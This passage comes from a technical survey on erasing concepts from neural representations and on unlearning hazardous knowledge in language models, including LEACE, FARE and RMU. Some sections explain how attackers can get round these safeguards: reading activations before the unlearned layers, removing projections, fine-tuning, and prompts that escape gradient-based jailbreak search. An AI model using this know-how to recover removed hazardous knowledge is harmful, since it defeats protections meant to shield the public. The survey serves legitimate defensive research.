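Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an attribute is gone once the critic can no longer predict it. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either whether a tweet's mood was positive or negative or whether it had mentioned another user. The critic tried to predict the author's race (for which dialect served as a proxy), gender or age. Each attribute was evenly split, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

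On the mood task, the critic's accuracy for race was down to 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. By Fano's inequality, 59.7% accuracy implies a leak of at least 0.03 bits, where the critic had suggested none. The other combinations gave similar results:

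| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without a critic in training | Attacker's accuracy with one | Task accuracy without | Task accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Stronger critics did not eliminate the leakage. When the encoder was trained to predict mood, using five critics reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its task. Tripling the critic's weight raised the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%, and at five times the weight the mood predictor did no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers can't trust the critic's score and should always train a separate attacker.

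Some of this evidence later proved weaker than it looked. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, tested the gender and age attackers on new data. Accuracy was about 53–54% on tweets by authors the attackers had not seen in training, and mostly close to 50% on other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews. The attackers seem to have learned quirks of one sample. Attackers on encoders trained without a critic also did poorly on most of the new data, so these encoders may have held little general information about gender or age. Barrett and colleagues did not re-examine race, where the leak was largest. Probes can therefore overstate a leak as well as understate it, so even a successful probe needs testing on new data.

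Moyer and colleagues found the same gap between critics and later attackers when they used census records to predict income while hiding gender. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 67.5% of the time. After adversarial training, a new attacker identified gender 88.8% of the time, although the critic used in training had done badly. After bottleneck training, the figure was 77.6%, with slightly better accuracy on income (84.2% against 83.1%). The bottleneck was clearly better, but the attacker still beat guessing by ten points, so including an upper bound in the objective did not make the leak negligible.

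*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari et al., 2026) found the same problem in a model that predicted the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. The researchers gave the critic five updates for every two of the encoder's adversarial updates, to make it a strong attacker. The critic's loss rose and levelled off, as it should if the encoder is hiding the attributes, but a linear probe trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about them. Increasing the adversarial pressure mostly lowered the probe's accuracy, though not steadily, and the attributes remained detectable. The critic had several layers while the probe was only linear, so the critic is very unlikely to have failed because it was too small. More likely, it never reached its optimum against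 a changing encoder.

### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019) compare the two families most systematically, in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They say a model overlearns when it is trained for one simple task but also learns to recognise things the task doesn't require. Their attacker sees only a hidden state, but can run the encoder on other inputs and has a set of labelled examples half the size of the training data. The attacker runs these examples through the encoder and uses the results to train a network to predict the attribute. The network has the same architecture as the critic in adversarial training.

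One of their seven datasets was Places365, a collection of photographs labelled with 365 types of scene. The task was to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and the attribute to hide was the exact type of scene. The table gives the results for this and four other datasets, with "chance" meaning the accuracy of always guessing the most common value:

| Dataset and hidden attribute | Chance | Attack: uncensored | Attack: adversarial | Attack: bottleneck | Task: uncensored | Task: adversarial | Task: bottleneck |
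|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, scene type | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% | 91.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| FaceScrub, identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| UTKFace, race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 90.4% | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Health, patient's age range | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% | 84.3% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| PIPA, faces from same photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% | 77.3% | 52.0% | 29.6% |

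On Places365, the bottleneck reduced task accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and brought the attacker's accuracy close to chance. Some of the remaining leak was probably unavoidable, because knowing the answer to the task (whether a scene is indoors or outdoors) rules out about half of the scene types and roughly doubles the chance of guessing the right one.

The bottleneck did much worse on PIPA, where the task was to identify people from photographs of their heads and the attribute to hide was whether two heads came from the same photograph. The attacker still reached 82.0% accuracy, while task accuracy fell from 77.3% to 29.6%. The number of bits that each task and attribute requires may explain the difference. An indoor-or-outdoor answer takes about 1 bit and a scene type about 8.5, so a tight KL cap can preserve the answer while removing most of the information about scene type. On PIPA,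 the task requires more information than the attribute, since identifying one of 2,000 people takes up to 11 bits and the attribute takes at most one. A bottleneck therefore seems best suited to hiding a detailed attribute while preserving a simple task. A developer removing one narrow topic from a model with broad knowledge needs the opposite.

Song and Shmatikov also devised a second attack, called de-censoring. The attacker first trains a separate network to recognise scene types from photographs. A translator network then learns to turn each censored hidden state into the features that this separate network computes for the same photograph, and a final network predicts the scene type from the translation. On Places365, this raised the attacker's accuracy from 12.6% to 19.7% against adversarial training, but only from 2.3% to 3.1% against the bottleneck. The translator's only input is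 the hidden state, so by the data processing inequality it can't have added information about the scene, and the first attack must have missed information that the hidden state already contained. On FaceScrub, the second attack identified people more than 40% of the time after adversarial training, which is more often than the first attack did with no censoring.

Stronger censoring mostly failed to reduce the leak and often hurt the task. Raising the critic's weight lowered task accuracy on FaceScrub and on a set of tweets but hardly affected the attacker, and on two other datasets it helped the attacker. With the bottleneck, a larger β reduced the leak but sometimes stopped the model from learning its task. A larger λ, the weight on I(Z; A), left the attacker's accuracy unchanged on three datasets while ruining the task. Song and Shmatikov explain that the reconstruction loss dominated the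 objective, so the hidden state kept too much information about the input.

Both methods also require a list of attributes to hide, with labelled examples of each. To see what happens to attributes missing from such a list, Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race. They ran faces of four races through these classifiers and tried to predict race from the hidden states. Their predictions were correct 60.8% to 62.0% of the time, depending on the race used in training, almost the same as the 62.2% for a classifier trained on all four races. The features that distinguish the faces of men and women apparently also distinguish race. This is a serious problem for removing hazardous knowledge, because a developer can't label every dangerous capability in advance.

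Censoring one layer also did little against an attacker who can fine-tune the model. Song and Shmatikov censored identity in the last layer of a FaceScrub gender classifier, then built new identity classifiers on top of each layer. These all beat classifiers trained from scratch, by 1.6 to 5.6 points at the strongest censoring setting. Censoring the first layer at the same strength removed the advantage but lowered gender accuracy by 45 points.

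### When less dependence is enough

Fairness researchers can reply that these attacks are the wrong test for fairness. An employer who wants fair hiring needs decisions that depend less on gender, which may not require making gender impossible to infer from the data. A common measure is the parity gap Δ, the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision. Reducing Δ from 30 percentage points to 5 is an improvement, even if some information about gender remains.

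Gupta and colleagues give this reply a mathematical basis. They prove that I(Z; A) limits the parity gap of every decision rule that uses only Z, so that a smaller leak guarantees a smaller maximum gap. For two groups of equal size, the tightest limit of this kind is

I(Z; A) ≥ 1 − h((1 + Δ)/2)

where h is the binary entropy function from Fano's inequality. A leak of 0.1 bits allows a gap of up to 37 percentage points, and a leak of 0.01 bits allows up to 12. Partial removal is therefore worth something in fairness, provided that the developer has an upper bound on the leak. A low score from a critic does not provide one.

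The bound also matters because the people who use the data may not cooperate. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warn in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that users with more powerful models than the developer's may recover the protected attribute, which makes it hard for auditors and regulators to certify such data as fair.

*FARE* (2022) shows that a certificate would need to bound the balanced accuracy of the best possible adversary, meaning the average of its accuracy on the two groups. Any decision rule can be used as an adversary by treating a favourable decision as a guess that the person belongs to the favoured group. A rule with a parity gap of Δ then has a balanced accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2. So if the best possible adversary has a balanced accuracy of 55%, no decision rule can have a parity gap of more than 10 percentage points.

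This again depends on knowing the best possible adversary. If Z can take only a few values, a developer can find that adversary by counting how often each value occurs in each group, with a margin for sampling error. Counting does not work for a language model's hidden state, because it is a vector of thousands of numbers that almost never repeats exactly.

Partial removal is also harder to justify for hazardous knowledge than for fairness. A parity gap is an average over many decisions, while a single correct answer about a hazardous topic can be enough to do harm.

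## Guarantees against a limited class of decoders

Nobody can find the best possible decoder for a language model's hidden states, so a developer can instead choose a class of decoders, V, and try to prove that no decoder in V recovers the concept. This is a weaker standard than perfect erasure, which rules out all decoders, and its value depends on whether real attackers use decoders in V.

### Usable information

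Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the weaker standard an exact form. Each predictor in V turns a hidden state Z into probabilities for the values of a concept A. V must also contain predictors that ignore Z, so that seeing Z never makes the attacker worse off. The uncertainty left for an attacker limited to V is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V achieves:

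H_V(A | Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(A | Z)

Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over the best predictor in V that ignores Z:

I_V(Z → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | Z)

This quantity equals the mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V is the set of critics that an adversarial method can train, the quantity is the leak that the best of those critics would detect.

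Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with further computation. Suppose Z is an encrypted message and A is its topic. With unlimited computing power, anyone could decrypt the message, so it has as much mutual information with the topic as the plain text does. But a program that sorts ordinary English by topic gets almost nothing from the encrypted version. If t is the decryption step and V is a class of such programs, then

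I_V(t(Z) → A) > I_V(Z → A) ≈ 0

The data processing inequality therefore fails for usable information. Even if a layer has zero usable information about a concept, later layers may make information about it usable, as decryption does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same situation in trained networks, where a representation that stores a concept in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with the concept but little usable information about it.

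In return, usable information is much easier to estimate. Suppose that the logarithms of all the probabilities that V's predictors assign lie between −B and B. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples is off by at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the predictors in V can fit pure noise. It usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N but is larger for more flexible classes. If no predictor assigns a probability below 1%, B is about 6.6 bits. Bringing the second term down to 0.1 bits at 95% confidence then takes about 130,000 labelled examples. That is a lot but possible, whereas no sample size gives a comparable bound for mutual information without further assumptions.

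The choice of V matters in practice. On three fairness datasets, Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover the attribute with other families. The features mostly hid the attribute from the family used in training but leaked it to the others.

### Linear erasure

The strongest results are for linear predictors. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues say that a hidden state linearly guards a concept if no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss, including log-loss and squared error. They prove that this holds exactly when all classes have the same mean hidden state.

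When the classes have equal means, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor. Because the loss is convex, replacing each of a linear predictor's predictions with its average prediction for that class never raises the average loss. That average depends only on the class's mean hidden state, so with equal means every class gets the same average prediction. The result is a constant predictor that does at least as well as the original. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant predictor lowers its log-loss.

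Equal means are also equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate of the hidden state and every class label. A developer can therefore achieve linear guarding with a single formula and no adversarial training. Let x be the original hidden state, μ its mean, Σ_XX its covariance matrix, and Σ_XA the matrix of covariances between its coordinates and the class labels. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) computes

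z = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

The matrix W is the inverse square root of Σ_XX (a pseudo-inverse if necessary). Multiplying by W "whitens" the data, making all directions uncorrelated and equal in variance. P then projects the whitened data onto the space spanned by the columns of W Σ_XA, where the class means differ. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

With two classes and an invertible Σ_XX, the formula becomes simpler. If d is the difference between the class means, then

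z = x − d · [dᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ d]

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, and the class means differ only in the first. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the best linear prediction of it from the second. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so the prediction does too. Setting the first coordinate to a constant would also equalise the means, but it would destroy everything else stored there. Belrose and colleagues prove that, of all affine maps (a linear map plus a constant) that equalise the means, LEACE changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance.

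LEACE deletes far fewer dimensions than earlier methods such as INLP, which repeatedly trains linear probes and deletes the directions they use. To hide parts of speech in BERT, a language model from 2018, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear probe still beat the base rate. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to hide gender in BERT's vectors for short biographies, linear gender probes fell to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

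The effect on fairness was less stable. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158. Erasure makes the mean vectors for women and men equal across all biographies, but not necessarily within each profession.

### What linear guarding misses

The two-coin example from the previous section shows that a linear guarantee can hold while all the information about a concept remains. Each coin is recorded as +1 or −1, and the concept is whether they match. The matching points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), and so do the points that don't match. The class means are already equal, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged. Like the critic in that example, the best logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) learns nothing,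 so the linearly usable information is zero even though the mutual information is one full bit.

A network with two hidden units recovers that bit. One unit outputs the sum of the coordinates if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for the negative of the sum. Their outputs add up to 2 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. Language models contain many layers of such units, so the layer after an erased one could perform this calculation.

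Even against linear classifiers, the guarantee does not limit accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. In the coin example, guessing "match" only when the sum exceeds 1 is correct for three of the four points. A linear classifier can do much better on other data. Suppose a hidden state is a single number that is always 0 in one class, and in the other is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both classes have a mean of 0, but if they are equally common, a threshold at one half identifies the class correctly 95% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about scores that rank pairs of examples, and here the raw number ranks 90% of pairs correctly. Logistic regression would not find the threshold, but an attacker can search for one directly.

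The means are also exactly equal only on the sample used to compute them. They will differ slightly on new text and may differ a lot on a different kind of text.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, ask whether the predictions of a later classifier can leak a concept from guarded hidden states. They study log-linear models, which convert weighted sums to probabilities with the softmax. They prove that a later classifier with two possible outputs can't leak more than the guarding allows. But their proof assumes guarding against threshold classifiers with a fixed level of confidence, and equal means don't ensure that. The 75% rule for the coins is a two-output classifier whose output leaks about 0.31 bits.

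Even that protection fails when a classifier has more than two outputs. Suppose it has four, with weight vectors that point towards the four corners in the coin example. The output with the highest score identifies the corner, and the corner determines whether the coins match. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this more generally for concepts that are constant within regions bounded by flat surfaces.

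This matters for language models because their last step is a log-linear classifier with one output for each token in the vocabulary. The logits are linear in the hidden state, but choosing the highest one is not, so linearity doesn't prevent this step from recovering an erased concept, although earlier work had argued that it does. The theorem shows only that a leaking classifier exists, so researchers have to test whether a particular model's output layer leaks.

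Belrose and colleagues address later layers by applying LEACE at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They start with the first layer, erase the concept, run the next layer on the erased states, and fit a new projection there. If one layer converts a hidden nonlinear pattern into a linear one, the next projection can remove it. They tested this by scrubbing part-of-speech information from two families of language models. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, for which lower is better:

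| Model | Unchanged | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Using token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

After scrubbing, both Pythia models predicted text worse than a method that ignores context. Erasing the same number of random directions did little harm, so the damage came from losing part-of-speech information. Part of speech is useful for predicting almost every word, and erasing a narrower concept might do much less harm. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on narrower concepts but did not run any.

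### Nonlinear erasure

Kernel methods extend linear erasure by mapping each hidden state to a larger set of features. In the coin example, adding the product of the two coordinates, which is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, would let linear erasure remove the concept. But the proof covers only decoders that are linear in the expanded features, and Belrose and colleagues report that erasure fitted with one kernel protects poorly against decoders that use other kernels.

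Rate-distortion methods, such as FaRM and its kernel version KRaM, spread out the vectors within each group so that the groups no longer form recognisable clusters. They measure spread by how many bits it takes to store the vectors at a given precision. Spreading them out doesn't guarantee that the vectors are independent of the concept, and nonlinear probes can still recover part of it.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, target independence directly. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This criterion looks for pairs of functions, one of the hidden state and one of the concept, that vary together, and it adds up their squared covariances. From n examples, the estimate is

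HSIC ≈ trace(K H L H) / n²

K is an n-by-n table of similarities between hidden states, L is the corresponding table for concept labels, and H subtracts the averages. For suitable kernels, the true HSIC is zero exactly when the hidden state and the concept are independent, so a true HSIC of zero would protect against every decoder.

The theorem does not certify the trained encoder, because Akbari and colleagues can only minimise an estimate of dependence from a finite sample. They also have to assume that any dependence is fairly smooth, since sufficiently irregular functions can fit spurious patterns in any finite sample. The estimate would therefore probably miss an encrypted copy of the label.

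Their experiments are nevertheless encouraging. On BERT vectors for biographies and two sets of tweets, they tested each method with several nonlinear probes and reported the most accurate probe's result. The best earlier methods left the probes 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought them close to chance. Erasure also preserved more useful information on the more capable models. The team takes this as a sign that the trade-off between erasing and preserving information depends partly on how a model organises it.

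Simai and colleagues add an HSIC penalty to the reconstruction method described earlier. That method's guarantee requires exact independence. On BERT's vectors for biographies, when probes predicted gender at close to chance, their method kept about 74% accuracy on profession, compared with about 61% for the better version of Obliviator. On vectors from a LLaMA model, the methods were compared when probes still predicted gender with about 63% accuracy, so some gender information remained.

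Saillenfest reports that MUtE, described earlier, brought nonlinear probes down to the base rate on four text datasets. His fairness results suggest that the probes missed some gender information in the biographies, where the parity gap of a profession classifier fell only from 0.572 to 0.391. If the erased vectors had been independent of gender, every classifier trained on them would have had a gap of zero, apart from sampling noise.

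None of these methods' trained encoders has been proven to hide a concept from all nonlinear decoders. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that doing this without destroying the hidden states is computationally infeasible, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. They point out that a network could in principle store a concept in encrypted form, and there is no obvious way to selectively remove a concept that can't be detected.

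### FARE and finite-sample certificates

*FARE* provides a certificate against every decoder by restricting what the encoder can output. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells using tests such as whether they are over 24. Everyone in a cell gets the same vector, so a decoder can learn only which cell a person is in.

With finitely many cells, the best adversary is easy to describe. Let p₀(i) and p₁(i) be the fractions of the two groups that fall into cell i. The adversary guesses the group with the larger fraction, so its balanced accuracy is

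½ Σ max(p₀(i), p₁(i))

A developer has only a sample from which to estimate this sum. The procedure in *FARE* therefore calculates confidence limits for the overall sizes of the two groups and for the mix of groups in each cell. It then allows for sampling error in how common the cells are. Together these give an upper limit S on the adversary's balanced accuracy, which holds with 95% confidence. No classifier that uses the encoded data can then have a parity gap above

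T = 2S − 1

The certificate requires no assumptions about the data distribution or the type of classifier, but the sample must come from the population in which people will use the encoder.

On a dataset of patients' health records with age as the sensitive attribute, a neural network trained on one encoder's output reached 79.3% accuracy with a measured parity gap of 26.2 percentage points, below the certified limit of 39.1 points. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the encoded data, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first network, but all stayed below the limit. Across the main experiments, classifiers using the most accurate FARE encoders were at most 1.5 points less accurate than those using the original data.

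The certificates were looser when the team reused encoded health data for other prediction tasks. For one task, the certified limit was 73 points, although the measured gap was at most 20. The guarantee is valid but allows a lot of discrimination.

The number of examples per cell largely determines how tight a certificate can be. Suppose an encoder has 100 cells, and the sample has 500 people from each group in every cell. The measured leak is zero, but the confidence limits for the cells alone would raise the certified gap to roughly 11 points. With only one person sampled per cell, the sample can't rule out that each cell contains a single group, so the certificate is worthless.

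A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is close to this last case, because almost every text produces its own hidden state. A developer could restrict each state to one of 1,000 cells, but it would then carry at most 10 bits about all the text the model had processed. The states at many tokens and layers could carry more between them, but an attacker could read them all together, and the number of possible combinations would soon exceed the size of any sample.

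*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) proves that this difficulty isn't specific to decision trees. A finite sample can reliably certify an encoder only if the chi-squared mutual information between the input and the hidden state is finite. This quantity resembles ordinary mutual information but gives much more weight to rare hidden states. If an encoder gives every input a different hidden state, then for some data distributions the hidden state fully reveals the attribute, but every finite-sample audit finds nothing. This is a worst-case result, so a particular model may not leak, but no finite-sample audit can certify such an encoder for every distribution.

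Adding random noise to the hidden states restores a guarantee. Let L be the length of the longest hidden state, σ the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of examples from the two groups. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that the expected error in the certified gap can be kept below

2 exp(L² / 2σ²) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

If L is three times σ, keeping this bound below 10 percentage points takes about 13 million examples from each group. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel implies that such a hidden state can carry at most 6.5 bits about the text. If L is ten times σ, the state can carry up to about 72 bits, but the bound requires more than 10⁴⁶ examples. Adding noise could work for compact descriptions of people, but these figures make it impractical for a language model's hidden states.

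### From fixed hidden states to retrained models

An attacker with the weights has simpler options than building a better decoder. LEACE adds a projection after a layer that still computes the original hidden state, so the attacker can delete the projection or read the state before it. A developer could build the projection into the released weights, but fine-tuning can change those weights.

Even if the attacker had to leave the projection in place, it would block only the directions chosen before release. Fine-tuning could change the earlier layers to write the concept along another direction and the later layers to read it there. Refitting the projection after every update would prevent this, but the earlier layers could then encode the concept by whether two coordinates match, which leaves the class means equal. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training would find such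 an encoding.

The certificate in *FARE* likewise applies only to the encoder the developer tested, and fine-tuning produces a different encoder. Expanding the decoder class V to include every decoder would not help, because an attacker who fine-tunes the model changes the hidden states.

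## Applying these methods to hazardous knowledge in language models

To use any of these methods, a developer has to choose the variable that the hidden states should not reveal. In the fairness experiments, it was a fact about the input, such as the race of the person who wrote a tweet. Hazardous knowledge, however, is a rule stored in the model's weights that leads from questions to answers. When someone asks how to make a pathogen spread faster, the input contains only the question.

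The topic of a prompt, such as whether it concerns virology, is the closest match to a fairness attribute, but it is the wrong variable to erase. Topic is a simple label, so a developer could apply LEACE or a critic to it unchanged. However, linear erasure of the topic could leave the answers intact and make the model worse at recognising requests it should refuse. Perfect erasure would force virology prompts to share their hidden states with prompts on other subjects, which would ruin the answers to both. The correct answer is a more natural variable to erase, but erasing it raises a problem that does not arise with gender or age.

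### A question determines its answer

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has one correct answer, so the entropy of the answer is zero. Every hidden state therefore has zero mutual information with the answer, whether or not the model has learned any geography. The mutual information can be above zero only if the question varies. If the country is Australia, Kenya, Norway or Peru with equal probability, the answer S is Canberra, Nairobi, Oslo or Lima, and its entropy is 2 bits.

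Let X be the question and Z the hidden state, and suppose that the four questions produce four different hidden states. Then Z determines X, and X determines S, so

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits

This calculation doesn't require the model to have learned anything. A network with random weights also has the full 2 bits if it gives the four questions different vectors. Someone with an atlas could run each question through the network, record the vector, and look up the matching capital.

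Conditioning on the question doesn't help, because the question determines the answer, so I(S; Z | X) is zero for every model. Without conditioning, mutual information is at its maximum for any model that distinguishes the questions from one another. Neither version can therefore be used to tell whether a model contains knowledge of the capitals.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard language model with random initial weights almost surely gives every prompt a different hidden state at its last token. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is ruled out by finding one set of weights that gives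 the two prompts different hidden states. In the second case, random weights have zero probability of landing in the set where the distance is zero. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result extends to all of them at once.

Training doesn't change this, because Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but can't squash a region with volume into a set without any. Their theorem covers training on the usual prediction loss and treats weights as exact real numbers. Computers round them, which could in principle make two prompts collide, but the team found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models.

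They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the model's weights and the hidden states at every token of one layer. It tries each token in the vocabulary in the first position until the hidden state matches, then does the same for each later position. The model's full list of next-token probabilities can also be enough in theory, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to these probabilities.

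Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had drawn the same conclusion about grammar. If BERT gives every sentence its own hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. They argued that to draw conclusions about the model, researchers need a formal definition of how easy the information is to extract.

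I(S; Z) can reach zero only if the model can no longer distinguish the questions. Each capital belongs to one country, so H(X | S) is zero, and by the limit on perfect erasure no information about the country can survive. The model could then no longer identify which of the four countries is in Africa. Erasing the answer letter on a multiple-choice exam would remove less information, because many questions share a letter. But the letter depends on the order of the options, so a guarantee about it would not cover the same question asked without options.

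### Three quantities to reduce

A developer could instead reduce the information that hidden states have about the forget text itself, I(X; Z), which avoids having to specify the answers. *CRFU* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models trained with an information bottleneck, by retraining the encoder to have less information about the data a user asks to remove. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this improved the defence against reconstruction of the removed images by about 200% and lowered accuracy by 1.5%. Removing an image of a digit doesn't affect the other digits, but a language model can't understand a question about viruses if the question is removed from its hidden states.

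The second candidate is usable information about the answer, which counts only what a decoder from a limited class V can extract. This can separate a trained model from an untrained one, unless the best decoder in V simply stores the answers itself. A hidden state in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 numbers and WMDP has only 1,273 biology questions, so a linear decoder could usually fit any set of answers to them, even with an untrained network. Testing decoders on questions they were not trained on avoids this problem. For example, a small decoder trained on the capitals of Norway and Kenya has no information about Peru's capital except what the hidden state supplies.

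The third candidate is I(D; θ), the information that the weights θ contain about the forget data D. This can be above zero only if the data is random. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the training documents name Arden or Belford as the capital of an invented country, weights trained on those documents can contain up to 1 bit of information about the toss, while random weights contain none. This is a sensible measure of learning for invented facts, but the capital of Australia isn't random. Weights could be independent of everything random about the forget documents, such as their wording, and the model could still answer "Canberra".

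Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Information Bottleneck*, acknowledge that developers usually have only one version of the dataset. They make the problem manageable by assuming that each data point depends only on its neighbours, and derive an upper bound on the information in the weights. But their formula uses the data that remains after removal, so a low value doesn't directly limit what the weights hold about the data requested for removal.

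In the example with the capitals, the quantities compare as follows:

| Quantity | Untrained network | Network that knows the capitals | What zero would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between question and hidden state | 2 bits | 2 bits | The model can't tell the countries apart |
| Mutual information between answer and hidden state | 2 bits | 2 bits | The same |
| Usable information about the answer, on new countries | About zero | Up to 2 bits | No decoder in V can read off the capital |
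| Mutual information between forget data and weights | Zero | Zero if only the fact remains | The weights don't depend on anything random in the forget data |

Of these quantities, usable information comes closest to what people mean by knowledge, but the best-known method for removing hazardous knowledge uses none of them.

### RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues released with WMDP, fine-tunes a model to produce a meaningless hidden state whenever it reads hazardous text. Let h(x) be the hidden state at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) the hidden state of the original model at the same layer. RMU minimises

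L = average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The vector u is a random direction fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along it the hidden states should go. The first term pulls the hidden states for forget text towards the single point c·u. The second term keeps the hidden states for retain text where they were, and α sets the weight of this second term.

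An earlier version of the method chose the direction by comparing the model's hidden states for prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". It then pushed the hidden states for the forget text in the direction of the novice. The final version uses a random vector instead.

Li and colleagues took the forget text for biology from research papers and the forget text for cybersecurity from GitHub. They left chemistry out because they were unsure that the benefit of unlearning it would justify the damage to the model's general abilities. They used Wikipedia text as the retain set because they had found that closely related text could teach the model the hazardous material again. RMU's main side effect was that the models also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, and the choice of retain set probably contributed to this.

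RMU worked on larger models as well as on Zephyr-7B. Yi-34B's score on the biology questions fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, while its general knowledge score fell from 72.6% to 70.6%. Mixtral-8x7B's biology score fell from 74.8% to 34.0%, and its general knowledge score from 68.2% to 67.1%. Three earlier unlearning methods did worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B, with biology scores between 43.8% and 59.5% and much larger losses of general knowledge.

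If the first term of the loss reached exactly zero, every token of forget text would have the same hidden state, and I(X; Z) would be zero at that layer. This is the constant vector that achieves perfect erasure but makes the model useless, except that RMU applies it only to hazardous text. In practice the loss is never exactly zero, and the hidden state can still carry a lot of information when the loss is small. If the questions about the four capitals end up at four different points, each within 0.001 of c·u, the loss is at most one millionth, but the hidden state still identifies the country. A decoder can recover it by subtracting c·u and multiplying what is left by 1,000.

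In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues analyse RMU by treating this remaining error as random noise. They derive that the model's logits on hazardous questions should become more random, making it less confident in any particular token. They tested this on 3,260 WMDP questions and found that the highest logits were lower than in the original model. This helps explain why RMU models produce nonsense. But the error in a real network is not random noise, because the network computes it from the prompt.

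The same analysis explains why automated searches for jailbreak prompts fail against RMU. These searches use the gradient, which shows how the output would respond to small changes in the prompt. If the hidden state is almost constant, the gradient is almost zero and gives no useful indication of which changes would help. A working prompt is therefore harder to find, but one may still exist.

Dang and colleagues also found that RMU often fails in the middle and later layers, where hidden states are longer than c and the forget loss doesn't converge. Their Adaptive RMU fixes this by making the target's length proportional to that of the original hidden state. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes another variant, RSV, in which the target is the original hidden state plus a random vector. If that vector is the same for every prompt, even a perfect fit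 would remove no information, since subtracting the vector restores the original state.

RMU also leaves most of the model's weights unchanged, because Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update three neighbouring layers. An attacker who reads the activations at a layer before those three gets the same representation of a question as in the original model.

### RepNoise

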